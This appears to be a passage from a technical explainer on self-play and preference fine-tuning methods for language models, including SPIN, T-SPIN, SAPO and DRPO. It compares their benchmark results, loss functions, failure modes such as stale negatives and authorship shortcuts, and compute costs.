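Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations. They took 50,000 prompts and answers from the same dataset. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including the three shown.

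| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
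| DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

Further fine-tuning on the demonstrations made the model slightly worse, while SPIN, which trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own responses, improved it by five points. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of that gain. In its second round, SPIN overtook DPO without using any preference labels.

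The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the last round, so the later rounds would have changed the model less in any case. Training for more epochs in the first round didn't match the second round's performance, which supports regenerating the responses, although the second round also trained on twice as many pairs.

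The extra pairs in SPIN's training data came from an older model. In the published algorithm, the latest model generates every rejected response. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the official code instead draws them evenly from the two previous versions. The conference version of the SPIN paper mentions this in its experimental setup, but a reader who implemented only the algorithm would leave out the older model's responses.

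The mixture can prevent the overshooting. In the dinner example, the latest model almost never includes a slow dish, but the version before it did so 20% of the time. An even mixture of their lists contains slow dishes about 10% of the time. This matches the demonstrations, so training does not push the model to include slow dishes more often again.

Alami and colleagues tested the mixture on Gemma-2B and report that it was needed. They also had some success with sampling from all previous versions equally, an idea from game theory called fictitious play, and recommend it from the third round on. Their own variant, α-SPIN, changes the reference model to

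$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model before the first round and $\alpha$ is between zero and one. This is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the base model, and they report that it helped on certain tasks. The penalty also moves the stopping point. Once the model matches the demonstrations, the best fit is the reference model itself, which still lies partly towards the base model.

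### Equally good samples and recognisable authors

SPIN doesn't check whether a demonstration is better than the model's response. Early in training, the demonstration usually is better. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as the historical favourite, while the starting model invents exact percentages. But even when the model later writes a response as good as the demonstration, SPIN labels it as rejected.

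If the model's samples match the demonstrations on average, the wrong labels cancel out over a large dataset. They still add noise, because every pair starts each round with the same weight, however close its two responses are in quality. On a small dataset, the model can also memorise which texts are the demonstrations. If its samples become better than the demonstrations, the labels are systematically wrong and training pulls the model back towards the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well the model can perform.

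Fresh sampling doesn't remove the difference in authorship between chosen and rejected responses. The SPIN paper describes its demonstrations as human-annotated, but they come from UltraChat, whose conversations were generated by OpenAI's models. The model being trained writes all the rejected responses, so it can learn to tell the two groups apart by authorship, the same shortcut that the audits found in other datasets. New samples still carry the current model's habits, so the shortcut remains until the model has copied the demonstrator's habits. SPIN's objective is meant to produce this copying, since it trains each new version to distinguish the two sources, but the result is poor for a developer who wanted the demonstrator's judgement and not its phrasing.

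One of the paper's examples, a question about how Horsham's economy compares with those of nearby towns, shows the difference. The demonstration disclaims access to the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the model's response also opens with a disclaimer about recent data, but then gives growth forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point and attributes them to a 2019 report. The model had learned to give the disclaimer but not to hold back specific figures. A single example can't show how common this is.

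Pairing the model's better samples with its worse ones avoids both problems, because both responses come from the same model and the chosen ones can improve as the model does. But it requires a judge, whose biases the model then learns. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models, the model judges its own samples, which works only if it can already recognise a better answer.

### Higher reward, lower probability

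Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that SPIN can give demonstrations a higher reward than the model's samples even when the model assigns the demonstrations a lower likelihood. The demonstrations had a higher log probability on average in the first round, but the samples did in the second and third. In nearly half of the second-round pairs, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower likelihood.

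This is possible because the implicit reward measures only the change since the last reset. Suppose a demonstration starts the round with a log probability of −120 and the model's sample starts with −80. If training moves them to −110 and −90, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ their rewards are +1 and −1. The model ranks the pair correctly by reward, but its own sample is still about 500 million times more likely than the demonstration. If the model wrote exactly like the demonstrator, the two log probabilities would be equal on average, so the gap suggests that SPIN had not reached its stopping point.

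Wang and colleagues remove the reference model and add a third response. Their method, T-SPIN, uses the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big) \;-\; \beta \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

where $y_0$ is a response from the model before any self-play. The first term prefers the demonstration to the latest sample, and the second prefers the latest sample to the original one. In most experiments $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0$ in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model.

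They argue that SPIN becomes unstable because its loss is constant when the sample and the demonstration are identical, which makes any model optimal. But a constant loss has no gradient, so such a pair would leave the model unchanged. Noise from pairs that differ in wording but not in quality is a more likely cause of the instability. The next table shows average scores over ten benchmarks with SPIN's starting model and dataset.

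| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN | T-SPIN without $y_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

T-SPIN improved in every round, while SPIN peaked in the third. T-SPIN without the original responses finished with a score between those of SPIN and full T-SPIN, so both of its changes to SPIN seem to help. After two rounds on 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN scored slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 (42.56 versus 42.01).

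The comparison may be unfair to SPIN. Wang and colleagues describe sampling from only the latest model in each round, so their version of SPIN seems to lack the stabilising mixture. The improvement is also narrow, as GSM8K and IFEval account for almost 90% of T-SPIN's total gain. T-SPIN's reward is a sum of log probabilities with no reference model and no division by length. SimPO without length normalisation has the same kind of reward and produced long, repetitive text, so developers who use T-SPIN should check the length of its answers.

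### Regenerating part of an answer

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, replaced the rounds with continuous sampling. Their method, SAPO, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Take a demonstration and pick a random point in it. Keep the text before that point and have a model rewrite the next 256 tokens.
2. Attach the rest of the original answer. The result is the rejected response, and the intact demonstration is the chosen one.
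3. Put the pair in a buffer that holds 2,000 pairs and discards the oldest ones first.
4. Train on pairs drawn from the buffer, favouring those that training has used least.

The model that rewrites the segment is a running average of the model in training. With Yin and colleagues' settings, about 94% of the average comes from the last eight training steps, so most of the staleness comes from the buffer.

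In the dinner list, SAPO might rewrite the omelette and keep the curry and tacos. The two responses then differ in less text than a SPIN pair, so differences in authorship can appear in fewer places. But the rewritten part may not fit what follows. If the model ends the list early, the original tacos appear after the closing sentence, and this break marks the response as rejected, as it does in truncated text. The new segment may also be as good as the old one.

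The table shows Yin and colleagues' results after they changed parts of the method. They used Llama-3-8B and ORPO, a loss that does not use a reference model.

| Version | Average of six benchmarks | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
| Whole responses instead of segments | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
| Fully on-policy sampling | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |

Regenerating segments gave about the same quality as regenerating whole responses, so the main argument for segments is that they take less time to sample. Surprisingly, instruction following dropped sharply with fully on-policy samples. The six-benchmark average also fell, by 1.4 points, but on-policy sampling scored highest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop in instruction following to the volatility of a model that changes at every step. SPIN's mixture and CBPO's earlier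 answers helped, so some older samples seem useful alongside new ones.

With DPO as the loss, they also tested resetting the reference model. Llama's IFEval score was 44.34 with a fixed reference, 47.05 when they periodically replaced it with the current model, and 48.28 with the running average instead. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding scores were 41.14, 41.47 and 44.60.

SAPO scored higher than SPIN on both the six-benchmark average and IFEval in all four combinations of model and loss. On AlpacaEval 2, SPIN scored higher with Llama, and SAPO scored higher with Mistral.

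### Teaching a personality

*Open Character Training* (2025) applies the same kind of pairing to an assistant's personality. A teacher model writes the chosen responses using a constitution that describes the intended character, and the student writes the rejected ones. The loss adds a likelihood term for the chosen responses and a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Style matters more here than in mathematics, because a warm or sceptical tone may be what the developer wants to teach. But the teacher's responses also contain habits unrelated to the constitution, such as favourite openings or the use of lists, and the labels don't distinguish these from the intended character. The likelihood term protects the chosen responses from displacement but rewards the student for copying everything in them. The divergence penalty limits how far the student moves, whether it is learning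 the character or the habits. If the student can play the character well enough, the developer could give it the constitution and have it write the chosen responses too, which would keep the teacher's habits out of them.

### Stale negatives

Once a model stops writing lists with a 50-minute dish, such lists no longer appear among its fresh samples, so training stops lowering their probability. A fixed dataset keeps presenting the same list as a rejected response, however unlikely the model has become to write it.

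In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this process using a response's remoteness, $D = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which grows as the model becomes less likely to write the response. They prove that each repeated push on an old negative makes it more remote without weakening the next push. For a choice among tokens, the push on the rejected token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, as in the squeezing example, so it approaches its maximum as that probability approaches zero.

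They also work out where training comes to rest when it pulls towards good examples and pushes away from bad ones. If $\rho$ is the total strength of the push divided by that of the pull, the resting point for $\rho$ below one is

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

where $m_+$ is the average of the good examples and $m_-$ that of the bad ones. Suppose a model only has to choose a cooking time, and the good examples average 20 minutes and the bad ones 50. At $\rho = 0.25$ it settles at 10 minutes, and at $\rho = 0.4$ at zero. A moderate push can usefully take the model beyond its good examples, but a stronger one takes it to absurd answers. From $\rho = 1$ there is no stable resting point. DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, so it sits at $\rho = 1$, and only the fading weights of separated pairs slow it down. Resetting the reference model restores those weights,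 so a developer who resets it while reusing old negatives starts the push on them again at full strength.

The remedy that Huo and colleagues propose, DRPO, multiplies the push on a negative by

$$\omega(D) = \exp\!\big(-\kappa\,\max(0,\ D-\tau)\big)$$

with a threshold $\tau$ and a rate $\kappa$. Up to the threshold, the push is unchanged. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.1 and $\kappa = 1$, the push falls to a tenth at a probability of 0.01 and to a hundredth at 0.001. This resembles the gate in Gate-DPO, but the program applies it to any negative update, not just to preference pairs.

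In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.32% | 8.48% | 66.24% |
| AsymRE, which rebalances the push and pull | 6.80% | 14.38% | 99.48% |
| TOPR, which also weakens the push on unlikely answers | 7.53% | 14.41% | 99.14% |
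| DRPO | 7.62% | 15.72% | 99.40% |

A third of the DPO model's answers were not valid arithmetic expressions. The model could already do the task before DPO, and it got worse with repeated training. This fits the theory, since the push on remote answers moves probability without controlling where it goes. Negatives still helped. In a smaller comparison, training on the correct answers alone solved 14.0% of puzzles in eight attempts, while DRPO's best setting solved 15.7%.

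The evidence is preliminary. The model is very small, and an unrelated program generated the bank of answers, so the negatives were off-policy from the start. No run regenerated them, so it is unclear how much of DPO's decline fresh samples would have prevented. The strongest causal test, in which removing only the remote negatives prevented collapse, used a model that outputs continuous numbers. In that kind of model, the push away from a negative grows without limit as the negative becomes more remote, whereas in a language model it levels off.

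### What regeneration costs

Chen and colleagues report that sampling 50,000 responses for SPIN took 1.45 hours per round on eight A100 graphics processors. Training on the same processors took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, because the mixture doubled the number of pairs. The middle row of the table gives the total of these times. The other rows are estimates of how long the same amount of training would take with other schedules at the same speeds.

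| When the model writes new negatives | Sampling | Training | Share spent on sampling | Oldest negatives in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 1.5 hours | 30.2 hours | 5% | From before training |
| Every round, as in SPIN | 5.8 hours | 30.2 hours | 16% | Up to two rounds old |
| For every training step | 20.2 hours | 30.2 hours | 40% | From the current model |

Sampling every round takes only about four hours more than sampling once, and sampling for every step adds another 14 hours. SAPO reduces the work of continuous sampling by rewriting only a segment of a response and reusing pairs from its buffer. Yin and colleagues also criticise SPIN for making training wait until the model has answered every prompt. T-SPIN needs one extra set of samples from the original model and a third response in each training example, but it doesn't need memory for a reference model.

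The estimates assume one sample per prompt. A developer who ranks five of the model's own samples per prompt would spend about 7 hours per round on sampling, nearly as long as SPIN spends on training, not counting the judge. Long reasoning answers would raise sampling's share of the time further, because a model generates text one token at a time but can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

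Later rounds also yield smaller gains per hour. SPIN's first round took under six hours and raised the average score by 2.66 points, while its fourth took ten hours and raised it by 0.19.
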